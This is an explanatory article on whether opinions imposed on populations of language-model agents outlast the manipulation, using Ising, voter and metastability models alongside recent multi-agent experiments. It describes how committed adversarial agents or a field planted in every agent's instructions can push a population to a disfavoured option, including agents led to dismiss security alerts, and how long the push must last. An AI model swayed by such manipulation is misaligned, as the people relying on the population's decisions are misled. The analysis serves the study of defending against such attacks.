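# Whether misalignment in AI agent populations outlasts manipulation: what Ising and voter models predict and what experiments show

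## What does it mean for an opinion to outlast its cause?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to make decisions, often after reading what other agents have decided. When many agents read one another's decisions, the whole population can settle on an opinion that few of its members would choose alone, and anyone who controls some of the agents can try to push it there. The question is whether the population stays there once the pushing stops. Physicists have long asked the same question about magnets, using the Ising model, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. Probabilists have asked it about the voter model, in which individuals copy one another. In both models, a collective state can outlast the influence that produced it, though for different reasons. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for the same effect in language-model agents and found that some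 populations stayed where the manipulation left them while others recovered.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes a population that kept an opinion after the agents that had caused it were removed. Fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, each had to support either "gender self-identification" (A) or "biological sex classification" (B). From an even split, such a population settles on A. The researchers added 35 committed agents, which never change their stated opinion (physicists also call them stubborn agents or zealots). These agents always stated B, and most of the fifty switched to B. When the researchers removed the 35, the population stayed at B. On a question about renewable energy, 225 committed agents moved a population of the same size, but it returned to its earlier opinion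 after they were removed.

### Measuring the opinion and the push

The collective opinion, m, is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

The average opinion, m, runs from −1 (everyone holds B) to +1 (everyone holds A). With 45 agents at A and five at B, m is +0.8. Physicists call this quantity magnetisation. How m changes depends on the update rule, which gives the probability that an agent adopts A, given what it sees and remembers. In the experiment above, the software picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, recorded its answer as its new opinion and picked again. The agent's response curve plots its probability of answering A against m.

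An outsider can push on this process in two ways. A field acts on every agent directly, like a sentence favouring B in everybody's instructions, and adds to whatever preference the agents already have (their bias, h). Committed agents leave the ordinary agents' rule alone and change what they see. If there are z committed agents for every ordinary one, all stating B, the ordinary agents face a visible opinion of

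m_seen = (m − z) / (1 + z)

With 35 agents committed to B and fifty ordinary ones, z is 0.7. Even when all fifty ordinary agents hold A, the visible opinion m_seen is only +0.18, close to an even split, so some of them answer B. As the ordinary agents' average opinion m falls to +0.5 and then to 0, m_seen falls to −0.12 and then to −0.41, so each switch to B makes the next one more likely. Suppose 48 of the fifty hold B when the committed agents leave. An agent now sees a majority of about 24 to one for B, made up entirely of ordinary agents.

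An attacked population can stay at B after the push is removed, even though its update rule is the same as before the attack. A population of the same agents that was never attacked would be at A under identical conditions. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. An update rule that can sustain both A and B is bistable, and one that can sustain only one of them is monostable.

When agents have memories, a cause can still influence them after it is removed. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), each agent keeps a record of its last five encounters, so a committed agent can still appear in those records after it leaves the population. An ordinary agent needs up to five new encounters to push out the last such entry. An opinion that lasts only until then has not really outlasted its cause.

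### Four things that can happen next

The population may quickly return to an A majority. This normally happens under a monostable rule, because agents who see a B majority still answer A often enough to erode it, and m climbs back within a few updates per agent.

A monostable population can also return to A very slowly, if the pull towards A almost vanishes at some point on the way. Mathematicians call this slow stretch a ghost, because it is left over from a steady state that exists under slightly different settings. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) explains it with a single variable x, which in the textbook case moves at speed r + x². When r is negative, x has two resting points. They merge at r = 0 and disappear when r is positive, so x then keeps increasing, but near x = 0 its speed is only about r. The full passage takes about π/√r units of time, which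 is 31 for r = 0.01 and 314 for r = 0.0001. In an agent population, r would stand for how far the bias exceeds the level at which the B state stops existing.

If the rule does sustain B against the agents' bias, the state is metastable. *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability* (Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues, 2014) defines a metastable system as one that stays trapped for an abnormally long time and then leaves suddenly at a random moment. In each round a few agents answer A, and the majority normally draws them back. Occasionally enough agents answer A at once that the majority can't draw them back, and the rest soon switch too. Because the population returns to the same state after each of the smaller departures, one that has held B for 500 rounds is no nearer to leaving than one that has held it for five, and the waiting time follows an exponential distribution.

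Finally, B may be an absorbing state, one that the update rule can never leave. If agents only copy one another and all of them hold B, no one is left to copy A from. But *Reduction from non-Markovian to Markovian dynamics* (2019) explains that in the voter model, unanimity is no longer absorbing if agents even occasionally choose on their own.

A push can also leave a population without a clear opinion. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), when committed agents made up a tenth of the population, they barely moved the average opinion but stopped most populations of one small model from agreeing at all.

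### Why a short look is not enough

Suppose someone watches fifty agents for thirty rounds after the cause is removed. Each agent answers about once a round, and m stays near −0.9 or below throughout. Slow return, metastability and absorption could each produce this result.

A metastable state that lasts 1,000 rounds on average has a 97% chance of holding for thirty, so a thirty-round experiment would probably not show it ending. Ten such runs without a single exit rule out, at 95% confidence, only average lifetimes below about 100 rounds. A slow return is also hard to detect. At m = −0.9, independent random answers from fifty agents make m vary by about 0.06 from round to round, too much to reveal a drift of 0.001 per round that would eventually undo the manipulation. Even unanimity is weak evidence that an opinion will last. If each of the fifty agents has a one in 10,000 chance of dissenting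 in each round, thirty rounds will pass without any dissent 86% of the time.

A temporary state can look permanent to an observer who stops watching too early. *On soft capacities, quasi-stationary distributions and the pathwise approach to metastability* (Bianchi, Gaudillière and Milanesi, 2018) simulates a magnet in which every atom starts out pointing against a weak field. Snapshots at times 471, 7,482 and 13,403 look like samples from one settled state, but the magnet began to reverse after roughly 15,000 units of time, and the reversal took only about 2,000. *Community assembly* describes the same problem in laboratory microbes, whose communities held different states for 20 to 40 generations, depending on the order in which species had arrived, and then converged on one.

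### Averages and single runs

Averaging over many runs would reveal a slow drift that noise hides in a single run. But an average can also show a smooth recovery that didn't occur in any of the populations.

Imagine 100 populations that all start at m = −0.9. Each stays there for a random time, 100 rounds on average, and then jumps to +0.9. Their mean follows

mean m(t) = 0.9 − 1.8 e^(−t/100)

The mean across populations passes through zero after 69 rounds. At that point about half the populations are still fully in the manipulated state, the other half have fully recovered, and none is near zero. A hundred populations that all recovered gradually along the same curve would produce the same mean. Bianchi and colleagues point out that, in metastable systems generally, you cannot use the mean over time to tell a late, abrupt exit from a steady relaxation. Similarly, Ramirez, San Miguel and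 Galla (2022), in *Local and global ordering dynamics in multi-state voter models*, found that in voter models with several opinions, disagreement averaged over runs decayed smoothly while individual runs moved through a series of long-lived states.

Deviations in individual runs can also cancel out. If opinion was in the middle of the scale before the attack, one run that ends too high and another that ends too low can average to what looks like a full recovery. When Magistrali and Shani removed the committed agents from four captured populations, the mean returned to the level they had forecast, but only one population finished within 0.05 of its own earlier level. That alone does not establish a second lasting state, because opinions in small populations drift considerably even without an attack. The distribution of individual runs is more informative than their mean. Two separate clusters,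 one at the old opinion and one at the manipulated opinion, point to bistability, while a single cluster that moves or widens does not.

### What counts as an agent, and as temperature

A language-model agent's weights stay fixed during an experiment, so its answer depends only on its prompt and on chance. Experiments differ in what the prompt contains.

De Marzo and colleagues give an agent a list of all the other agents' current opinions, under random names and in shuffled order, and ask it for one opinion. The prompt leaves out the agent's own previous answer, so the agent can't stick with B for the sake of consistency, even if it has answered B a hundred times. The only trace of the attack is in the opinions the other agents now hold.

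The alternative is to show an agent its own past encounters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same one of two words. Each agent's prompt records the words that it and its partners chose in up to five recent meetings. That allows 1,365 memory states, few enough for the researchers to extract the model's answer probabilities for each in advance. They could then simulate large populations by looking up these probabilities instead of running the model at each step.

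The agents in such a population usually all run on the same model and share its leanings, so they may agree without having influenced one another. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes tests to separate real influence from this effect. Studies of persistence should at least compare the attacked population with the same population before the attack or without one. If the agents would have drifted to B anyway, their holding B after the attack doesn't show that the manipulation had a lasting effect.

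A language model's sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours its leading answer. The model gives each possible next word a score w, and the software makes the word's probability proportional to e^(w/T), so a lower T favours the leading answer more. An agent that gives B 60% at T = 1 gives it 64% at T = 0.7 and 88% at T = 0.2. Physical temperature is different: it describes how easily atoms fall out of line with their neighbours. Its counterpart in a population of agents is 1/β, where β is conformity strength, a measure of how steeply agents follow the majority. An experimenter can set T directly but has to estimate β from the response curve.

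De Marzo and colleagues tried sampling temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on two models, and the curves nearly coincided, although in theory a lower temperature should make that curve steeper. The models may already have put almost all their probability on one answer to any particular prompt, in which case most of the variation came from the shuffled lists and random names.

Sampling settings also affect whether a state can be absorbing. The formula above never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a unanimous population can always break up. But De Marzo and colleagues ran their open-weight models with a common cutoff that keeps only the most likely answers, up to 95% of the total probability. If agents facing a unanimous list always give B a probability of 96%, the cutoff removes A, and unanimity at B becomes strictly absorbing.

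### What "collective misalignment" means here

De Marzo and colleagues and Flint and colleagues both use "collective misalignment" to describe a population that settles on an option its agents disfavour, whether or not that option is harmful. De Marzo and colleagues determine which option is disfavoured by looking at where the population goes from an even split. Flint and colleagues look at what a single agent chooses before any interaction. They also apply the term to cases in which interaction strengthens an existing preference or creates one where there was none.

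The two yardsticks can give different results. A lone Llama agent choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" leans towards "straight", but populations of six or more settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues classify this as a reversal of the agents' bias. If the yardstick is where the population settles when nobody pushes it, "gay" is its natural choice, and an attacker who forced it to "straight" would be causing misalignment.

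De Marzo and colleagues use a hundred opinion pairs, some of them trivial, such as pizza against pasta and coffee against tea. A population that prefers pizza but ends up choosing pasta counts as misaligned. Most of the other pairs are political disputes, in which a model's own leaning is hardly a standard of correctness. De Marzo and colleagues warn that a manipulated population would depart from human values, but that follows only where people also endorse the option the model favours.

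In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, agents monitor security alerts and either escalate or dismiss them, while committed agents argue for dismissal. Although this task sounds more dangerous, the researchers say that dismissing the alert in the main scenario is not objectively unsafe. The suspicious data transfer went to an approved vendor, and all the records match. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports collective failure in a stricter sense, with populations of four out of eight models coming to agree on objectively false claims. This happened without an attacker, because small shifts in ordinary exchanges added up.

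## Why does a ferromagnet stay magnetised when the field is switched off?

A ferromagnet, such as a piece of iron, stays magnetised because its atoms keep one another aligned. An outside field lines them up, and once enough of them point the same way, their combined influence can hold each atom in line without the field. The Ising model describes this mathematically. Applied to agents, it can be used to calculate how strongly they must conform for a population to sustain an opinion without outside pressure, and how much bias against that opinion the population can withstand.

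### From atoms to an update rule

Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved its simplest case in a thesis of 1924. Each atom i has a spin s_i, which is either +1 or −1, and the energy of the whole magnet is

E = −J Σ s_i s_j − h Σ s_i

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring spins and the second over all spins. In a ferromagnet the coupling, J, is positive, so two neighbours have less energy when they point the same way. The field, h, lowers the energy of every spin that points along it. Heat flips spins at random, which disrupts the alignment caused by the coupling and the field.

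The energy doesn't determine how a magnet changes over time, so Roy Glauber's *Time-Dependent Statistics of the Ising Model* (1963) added random spin flips whose probabilities depend on the neighbouring spins. In the form now called Glauber dynamics, one randomly chosen spin at a time takes a new value. The probability of each value is proportional to e^(−β × its energy), where β is the inverse of the temperature.

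We still have to decide which spins are neighbours. The easiest case to solve is the Curie-Weiss model, in which every spin is a neighbour of every other. Pierre Curie measured in 1895 how iron, nickel and magnetite lose their magnetism when heated, and Pierre Weiss proposed a theory of it in 1907. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) explains that Weiss's theory later turned out to be equivalent to letting all the particles interact. Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski call that assumption clearly unphysical in *Curie-Weiss magnet* (2013), since real atoms mostly affect those close by. The assumption suits the agents of De Marzo and colleagues much better, because each agent sees the opinions of all the others.

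To keep the total pull on a spin from growing with the size of the magnet, the model gives each pair a coupling of J/N. With J set to 1, a spin feels the average of the others, m, plus the field. Its energy is −(m + h) if it points up and +(m + h) if it points down. Reading "up" as opinion A, Glauber's rule gives

P(A) = e^(β(m+h)) / [e^(β(m+h)) + e^(−β(m+h))] = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and has a slope of one at zero. The formula is the agent's response curve, and the agent's expected opinion on the −1 to +1 scale is simply tanh[β(m + h)]. (Strictly, m should leave out the agent's own opinion, a difference of order 1/N.)

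With a bias of h = +0.1, agents answer as unbiased agents would if the collective opinion were 0.1 higher, so they are indifferent when B leads by 55% to 45%. The conformity strength, β, sets how sharply they respond on either side of that point. The results below follow from this response curve, which De Marzo and colleagues fitted to their agents. These results don't require an energy in the physicist's sense, which language models don't have.

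### One steady state or three

When one agent updates, an opinion that averages m gives way to one that averages tanh[β(m + h)]. The collective opinion therefore changes by (1/N){tanh[β(m + h)] − m} on average, a result that Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, derive for the case without a field. Over a round of N updates, a large population follows

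dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m

It comes to rest where

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This is the Curie-Weiss equation. It has no general solution in simple functions, but a graph shows how many solutions there are. The graph plots the straight line m and the curve tanh[β(m + h)] against m, and each crossing is a steady state. Where the curve lies above the line, agents answer A more often than is needed to keep m constant, so m rises, and where it lies below, m falls.

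We start with h = 0, where the curve passes through the origin with slope β. If β is below 1, the curve starts flatter than the line and flattens further, so they cross only at m = 0. At β = 0.8, agents who see m = 0.5 have an expected opinion of 0.38, agents who see 0.38 have an expected opinion of 0.29, and any initial majority fades away. If β is above 1, the curve starts steeper than the line but has to bend over before it reaches 1, so it crosses the line again on each side of the origin. At β = 2, agents who see 0.5 have an expected opinion of 0.76, agents who see 0.76 have an expected opinion of 0.91, and the sequence converges to 0.958. By symmetry, there is another steady state at −0.958. An even split is still a steady state, but the slightest majority in either direction grows. The curve can't cross the line more than three times, because it changes its direction of bending only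 once.

Levin and colleagues proved how this affects the time it takes for a population's state to stop depending on where it started. For β below 1, this takes about ln N / [2(1 − β)] rounds, or roughly ten rounds for fifty spins at β = 0.8. At β = 1, the time grows as the square root of N, and above 1 it grows at least exponentially with N. But when they restricted the magnetisation to one side of zero, the time was again proportional to ln N. A population can therefore settle quickly around one majority opinion and then keep that majority for a very long time.

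A bias moves the curve sideways and breaks the symmetry. With β = 2 and h = +0.1, the graph has these values:

| Collective opinion m | Agents' expected opinion | What m does |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −0.95 | rises |
| −0.93 | −0.93 | stays |
| −0.50 | −0.66 | falls |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | balances, but unstably |
| 0.00 | +0.20 | rises |
| +0.50 | +0.83 | rises |
| +0.97 | +0.97 | stays |
| +1.00 | +0.98 | falls |

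More precisely, the three steady states are +0.973, −0.930 and −0.203. In a population of fifty, the state at −0.930 has about 48 agents at B, even though all of them are biased towards A. An agent facing that majority answers A only 3.5% of the time, which is just enough to replace the agents who switch from A back to B.

A steady state is stable if the slope of the response curve there is below 1. For this curve, the slope at a steady state is β(1 − m²). At −0.930 it is 0.27, so if chance raises m by 0.1, the agents' expected opinion rises by only 0.027 and the disturbance halves in about one round. At −0.203 the slope is 1.92, so disturbances grow and the state is unstable. A large population that starts below −0.203 ends at B and one that starts above it ends at A, so about thirty of fifty agents have to hold B before the rest follow.

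### How much bias can the opposite state withstand?

Suppose the population is at B and the bias towards A gets stronger. The curve moves left, and the stable B crossing and the unstable crossing approach each other. At h = 0.25, still with β = 2, they are at −0.802 and −0.585. At a slightly larger bias they merge, and beyond it neither exists. The boundary where they merge is called the spinodal.

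At the moment of merging, the curve touches the line without crossing it, so the two have the same slope:

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives |m| = √(1 − 1/β)

The point must also satisfy the Curie-Weiss equation. Applying artanh, the inverse of tanh, to both sides of that equation gives artanh(m) = β(m + h), or h = artanh(m)/β − m. For the B state m is negative, and substituting m = −√(1 − 1/β) gives the limit:

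|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the square root is 0.7071 and its artanh is 0.8814, so the limit is 0.7071 − 0.4407 = 0.266. A bias of 0.1 is well inside it. The limit rises steeply with conformity:

| Conformity strength β | Largest bias the opposite state can withstand | Collective opinion when that state disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.047 | −0.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.138 | −0.58 |
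| 2 | 0.266 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.434 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 0.606 | −0.89 |

A population with a bias of 0.1 can hold the opposite opinion only if β is above about 1.37. The limit on the bias stays below 1 however strong the conformity, because with a bias of 1, agents facing a unanimous B population would be indifferent, and raising β would not make them favour B.

The last column of the table shows that the B state disappears abruptly as the bias grows, rather than fading gradually to zero. At β = 2, it still has m = −0.71, with about 85% of the agents at B, when it ceases to exist. A large majority therefore doesn't prove that the population is a safe distance from the boundary.

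Formulas for the spinodal can look different across sources. Kochmański and colleagues use h for what is written here as βh, so their limit at β = 2 is 0.533, but the boundary is the same.

Just past the boundary, the population goes through the slow passage earlier called a ghost. Near the point where the two states merged, the speed of m at β = 2 is about δ + √2 x², where δ is how far the bias exceeds 0.266 and x is the distance of m from −0.707. The passage time is therefore roughly π/√(√2 δ), which is 26 rounds for δ = 0.01 and 84 rounds for δ = 0.001.

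### The hysteresis loop

A large population with β = 2 and no bias of its own shows the dependence on the past when an outside field changes slowly enough for m to settle at each field strength. A strong field towards A, h = +0.5, first brings m to +0.995.

Reducing the field to zero lowers the collective opinion, m, only to +0.958. DoITPoMS's *Ferromagnetic Materials*, a university teaching package, calls the magnetisation left at zero field the remanent magnetisation, or remanence. When the field is then turned towards B, m is still +0.930 at h = −0.1, +0.873 at −0.2 and +0.802 at −0.25. At h = −0.266, m has reached +0.707 and the A state disappears, so m falls to −0.987.

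Raising the field again takes the population along a different path. At h = −0.1, where it held A on the way down, it now holds B, with m = −0.973. At zero field m is −0.958, and the population stays at B until the field exceeds +0.266, where m jumps to +0.987 and the loop closes. The coercive field is the field needed to bring the magnetisation to zero. Here m passes through zero only during the jump, so the coercive field equals the spinodal limit of 0.266.

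With β = 0.8 there is no loop. The same field of +0.5 produces a collective opinion of about +0.77, but the opinion returns to zero when the field does. An experimenter who changes the field too fast could still record a loop, because m takes several rounds to catch up and would lag behind the field in both directions. A small population can jump before the field reaches the coercive value, because chance may carry it past the unstable point.

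In a real piece of iron, hysteresis also comes from defects in the crystal. Iron divides into domains, regions whose atoms point the same way, and an outside field magnetises it by moving the walls between them. As DoITPoMS explains, small wall movements reverse when the field is removed, but larger ones carry the walls past defects, which pin them. Once the outside field is gone, the magnet's own demagnetising field starts to form reversed domains, but it isn't strong enough to push their walls back past the defects. The Curie-Weiss model has no walls or defects, since every spin neighbours every other, so its hysteresis comes from the response curve alone. The same would be true of agents who all see one another.

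### Removing a field, or removing an adversary

A magnet that stays magnetised can be a misleading model for a manipulated population. Switching off an electromagnet leaves no field, so the up and down states are equally favourable, and in the Curie-Weiss model any β above 1 is enough for the magnetisation to last.

When an adversary leaves a population of agents, the agents' own bias remains. If the adversary has pushed them towards the option they disfavour, this bias favours the opposite option, and the population stays where it was pushed only if β is above 1 and the bias is within the spinodal limit.

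For example, three large populations, all with β = 2, might have biases towards A of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. If an adversary adds a field of −0.6 to each, for instance through a sentence in every agent's instructions, all three end up almost unanimously at B, below −0.98, and an observer could hardly tell them apart. When the adversary removes the field, the unbiased population settles at −0.958, as a magnet would, and the one with a bias of 0.1 settles at −0.930. The one with a bias of 0.3 has no stable state near B, so it crosses an even split after about eleven rounds and ends at +0.988.

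The bias also makes it easier to undo the manipulation than to bring it about. In the population with h = 0.1, the total field has to fall below −0.266 to dislodge the A state, so the adversary's contribution must be stronger than 0.366. To release the population from B afterwards, a defender has to lift the total only from 0.1 to above 0.266, with a push of about 0.166. Either push can be temporary, but it must last until m has passed the unstable point. With the adversary's field of −0.6, that takes about two and a half rounds. If the adversary leaves after one round, m is still near +0.7 and the population recovers. (Committed agents also change how much weight the ordinary agents' opinions carry, so their thresholds need a separate calculation.)

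Standard treatments of the magnet tend to set the B state aside. Kochmański and colleagues calculate a free energy, which, up to a constant, is

F(m) = m²/2 − (1/β) ln cosh[β(m + h)]

The slope of F is m − tanh[β(m + h)], the negative of the drift, so on average the collective opinion always moves towards lower F. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, F is −0.260 at the A state, −0.069 at the B state and +0.010 at the unstable point between them. B is only a local minimum, and Kochmański and colleagues write that such solutions don't correspond to stable states and should be omitted. That is right for a magnet in equilibrium, which has had unlimited time to reach its lowest free energy. But a population that has just been attacked starts near B, and to return to A it has to cross the unstable point at m = −0.203. Its state is therefore metastable, and how long it lasts depends on the size of the population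 as well as on β and h.

### When agents see only their neighbours

Everything so far assumes that each agent sees the whole population. If agents see only a few neighbours, they may be unable to sustain a majority even without an opposing bias.

In a ring of agents, each agent looks at one neighbour on either side. If the two neighbours disagree, the agent picks A or B with equal probability. The border between a stretch of A and a stretch of B therefore moves at random, and nothing stops a stretch of dissenters from growing. Ising's thesis showed that such a one-dimensional magnet has no lasting order at any temperature above zero.

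Glauber solved exactly how the spins in a closed chain change over time. The spins of an agent's two neighbours add up to −2, 0 or +2, so without a field the agent's expected opinion is tanh(2βJ) times their average. This factor, the response slope, is below one however strong the coupling, so the collective opinion m shrinks at a rate of 1 − tanh(2βJ) per round. At βJ = 1, an agent whose two neighbours agree joins them 98% of the time, yet the collective opinion halves every 19 rounds. At βJ = 2, the agent joins them 99.97% of the time, and halving takes about 1,030 rounds. An opinion in a ring can therefore last a long time without being a second steady state.

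On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, lasting order becomes possible. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 puts the critical coupling, without a field, at

βJ = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.4407

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compares language-model agents on such a grid with this value. Under Glauber's rule, agents at this value join a three-to-one majority of their neighbours 85% of the time and a unanimous one 97% of the time. The slope of an agent's response to the average opinion of its four neighbours, measured at an even split, has to exceed 4 × 0.4407 = 1.76, compared with 1 in a population where everyone sees everyone. The threshold is higher on the grid because the majority among four neighbours often differs from the majority in the whole population.

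Onsager's threshold applies only when no bias remains. If the agents lean towards A and an adversary has left the whole grid at B, A can return by spreading from a local patch, which can't happen in the fully connected model. A few neighbouring agents may switch to A by chance. A small patch usually shrinks, because the agents along its edge are mostly surrounded by B. But the disadvantage at the edge grows with the patch's perimeter, while the advantage from the bias grows with its area. A patch that grows large enough by chance will therefore tend to spread, and it can take over the grid even if most agents were at B when it formed. On a large grid, the manipulated opinion may therefore not last, even when the bias is inside the Curie-Weiss limit.

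## How long does a state held against the bias last?

In an infinitely large, fully connected population with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards A, agents pushed to B would stay there forever. In a finite population, enough agents eventually switch to A at the same time, by chance, that the rest follow. The expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents if every agent sees every other, but adding agents can shorten the wait if they see only their neighbours.

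### The barrier in a fully connected population

When a population of fifty agents is in the B state, about two agents are at A. To escape, the population has to reach the unstable point at m = −0.203, where about twenty are at A. Between these two points, each update is more likely to remove an agent from A than to add one. With ten agents at A, for example, the next update adds one with a probability of 9.5% and removes one with a probability of 17.6%. A larger population needs proportionally more of these unlikely additions, so the chance of escaping shrinks exponentially with N.

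The free energy gives the exact rate. Den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, write it as

R(m) = −m²/2 − hm + (1/β){[(1+m)/2] ln[(1+m)/2] + [(1−m)/2] ln[(1−m)/2]}

The first two terms are the energy per agent. The last is an entropy term, which reflects how many ways there are to choose the agents that hold A. In the long run, the time a population spends near m is roughly proportional to e^(−βN R(m)). At the steady states, R differs from the F of the previous section only by a constant, so either can be used to compare them:

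barrier per agent = β[F(−0.203) − F(−0.930)] = 2 × (0.0101 + 0.0687) ≈ 0.158

The lifetime of the B state therefore grows roughly as e^(0.158N), and every four or five extra agents double it. The table shows this factor for β = 2 and three strengths of bias:

| Bias towards A | Barrier per agent | 12 agents | 50 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.327 | 50 | 12 million | 2 × 10^28 |
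| 0.1 | 0.158 | 7 | 2,600 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 1.6 | 7 | 2,400 |

All three biases are within the spinodal limit of 0.266, so B would be stable in every row if the population were infinite. With fifty agents, though, doubling the bias from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the factor from 2,600 to 7.

To convert these factors into times, we multiply them by a constant that depends on the update rule. Hendrik Kramers worked out such a constant in 1940 for a model of chemical reactions in which random collisions push a particle over an energy barrier. In 1966, Robert Griffiths, Chi-Yuan Weng and James Langer showed that metastable lifetimes in the fully connected magnet grow exponentially with its size. Den Hollander and Jovanovski give the full formula for the Metropolis rule, a common alternative to Glauber's. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, its constant is about 4.6 rounds. The same calculation for Glauber's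 rule gives about 7.7 rounds, so fifty agents would hold B for about 20,000 rounds on average. They would leave B in about one of every 700 thirty-round experiments.

The formula is accurate only for large N, but it gives a reasonable estimate for small populations. For twelve agents it predicts 51 rounds, while an exact solution of Glauber's rule gives about 60 for the population to go from unanimity at B to eleven agents at A. The estimate of β is a larger source of error. If the true value is 2.1 instead of 2, fifty agents hold B more than five times as long, and 200 agents almost a thousand times as long.

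Den Hollander and Jovanovski also study random networks in which each pair of agents is connected with a fixed probability p. The lifetime still grows exponentially with N, with the same exponent as in a fully connected population whose coupling is multiplied by p. If agents respond to the average opinion of those they see, rather than to the number of supporters, missing connections don't weaken the coupling, and the exponent is the same as in the original fully connected population.

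### Why a large grid can be less safe for B

On a grid, A can spread from a single patch, as described earlier, so it doesn't have to win over 40% of the whole population first. Rikvold, Tomita and colleagues (1994), in *Metastable lifetimes in a kinetic Ising model*, call such a patch a droplet and calculate how large it has to be. For a round droplet of radius r, the free energy is

F(r) = 2πσr − πΔr²

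Here σ is the amount each unit length of edge adds to F, and Δ, which is roughly proportional to the bias, is the amount each unit of area subtracts. F is highest at the critical size, r = σ/Δ, where it equals πσ²/Δ. This maximum doesn't depend on how large the grid is.

A larger grid has more places where a critical droplet can form. If one droplet is enough to take over the whole grid, the average lifetime of B is inversely proportional to the number of agents, so four times as many agents hold B for a quarter as long. On a still larger grid, several droplets form and merge before any one can cover the grid, and the lifetime no longer depends on grid size. Rikvold and colleagues found both patterns in simulations of grids from 64 × 64 to 720 × 720.

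The lifetime grows exponentially only when the grid is too small for a critical droplet or the bias is extremely weak, and even then it grows exponentially with the length of a side rather than with the number of agents. At 80% of the critical temperature and with a field of a tenth of the coupling J, a critical droplet covers about fifty sites, so a 7 × 7 grid of agents would have no room for one. In an experiment, that grid's B state might look very durable, but that would be little evidence of how long the state would last on a grid of thousands.

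In *Hysteresis loop areas in kinetic Ising models*, Sides, Rikvold and Novotny measured an average lifetime of 2,058 rounds on a 64 × 64 grid with the same temperature and field. With three times the field, it was 75 rounds. For comparison, the exponential factor is about 10^29 for a fully connected population of 4,096 spins, also at 80% of its critical temperature and with the same ratio between the field and the pull of a unanimous majority.

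When a single droplet ends B, B lasts much longer in some runs than in others, as does any metastable state that ends through one rare event. If many droplets form, the random differences between them average out, and every run returns to A at nearly the same time. An experimenter could easily mistake this predictable recovery for the behaviour of a population that never had a second state.

### A hysteresis loop with only one stable state

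One can also make the opposite mistake and infer a second stable state from a loop. A population with only one stable state can still trace a loop if the outside influence changes faster than m can respond. This lag is called rate-dependent hysteresis.

Chakrabarti and Acharyya, in *Dynamic transitions and hysteresis*, analyse it with the mean-field equation used here for fully connected agents, dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m. If β is below 1 and the field stays weak, this is approximately

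dm/dt = −(1 − β)m + βh(t)

Without a field, m decays at a rate of 1 − β per round. If the field oscillates as h₀ cos(ωt), m follows it with a delay, and the resulting loop has an area proportional to

ω / [(1 − β)² + ω²]

The loop is largest when ω equals 1 − β and disappears when the field changes very slowly. With β = 0.8 and h₀ = 0.05, it is largest when a full cycle takes about 31 rounds. In that case, the population still leans towards A when the field passes through zero on its way down, with m at about 0.10. If the cycle takes ten times as long, m at that point is 0.02, and if it takes a hundred times as long, 0.002. At β = 2, by contrast, a large population with no bias of its own still has m = 0.958 when the field returns to zero, even if the field changes very slowly.

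A loop that remains when the sweep is slowed is therefore evidence for a second state. But in a finite population, the loop of a metastable state also closes if the sweep is slow enough, because random fluctuations then have time to carry the population over the barrier. Chakrabarti and Acharyya point out that the mean-field equation has a permanent loop only because it leaves out these fluctuations.

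On a grid, the loop closes so slowly that it can seem permanent. Sides and colleagues found that its area eventually shrinks only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the sweep time. In one range of speeds, making the sweep ten times slower reduced the area by about 20%, and in a much slower range by only about 7%. A simple power law appeared to fit the area over a nearly 10,000-fold range of speeds, although the fitted exponent depended on the range used. Testing a few sweep speeds may therefore not show whether the loop is permanent or just slow to close.

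It is more direct to stop the sweep, remove the outside influence and keep watching. At β = 0.8, a lagging population loses 99% of its remaining deviation within about 23 rounds. It also helps to start some populations at A and others at B under the same final conditions. If there is only one stable state, the two groups converge at a rate that the response curve predicts. If the fully connected population is metastable, most runs that started at B stay near B, and the rest leave at scattered times.

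Changing the population size also helps distinguish lag from metastability. The equation for lag doesn't contain N, so 12 agents and 200 agents should return equally fast on average. Metastable lifetimes in a fully connected population grow exponentially with N. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, they are roughly 60 rounds for 12 agents, 400 for 25 and 20,000 for 50. An experiment could avoid the longest runs by using many populations of 10 to 25 agents, recording when each leaves B, and checking whether the logarithm of the average lifetime rises linearly with N.

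On a grid, a lifetime that rises with size is weaker evidence that a state will last. In *Protecting information via probabilistic cellular automata*, Ray, Laflamme and Kubica (2023) simulated a local update rule under a strong bias. When the noise was too high for the rule to sustain both states, the lifetime of the disfavoured state first rose with grid size, then peaked and fell. Someone who tested only the smaller grids would have wrongly concluded that the lifetime would keep rising.

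### A local rule that resists the bias

The droplet argument rules out a lasting B state in the Ising model with local interactions on a large grid where agents are biased towards A, but around 1980 Andrei Toom found an update rule that allows one. Each site on a square grid takes the majority state among itself and its neighbours to the north and east, and random errors then change some of the results. If errors towards A are more common than errors towards B, they act as a bias. As long as errors are rare enough, both the A state and the B state are still stable, even on an infinitely large grid.

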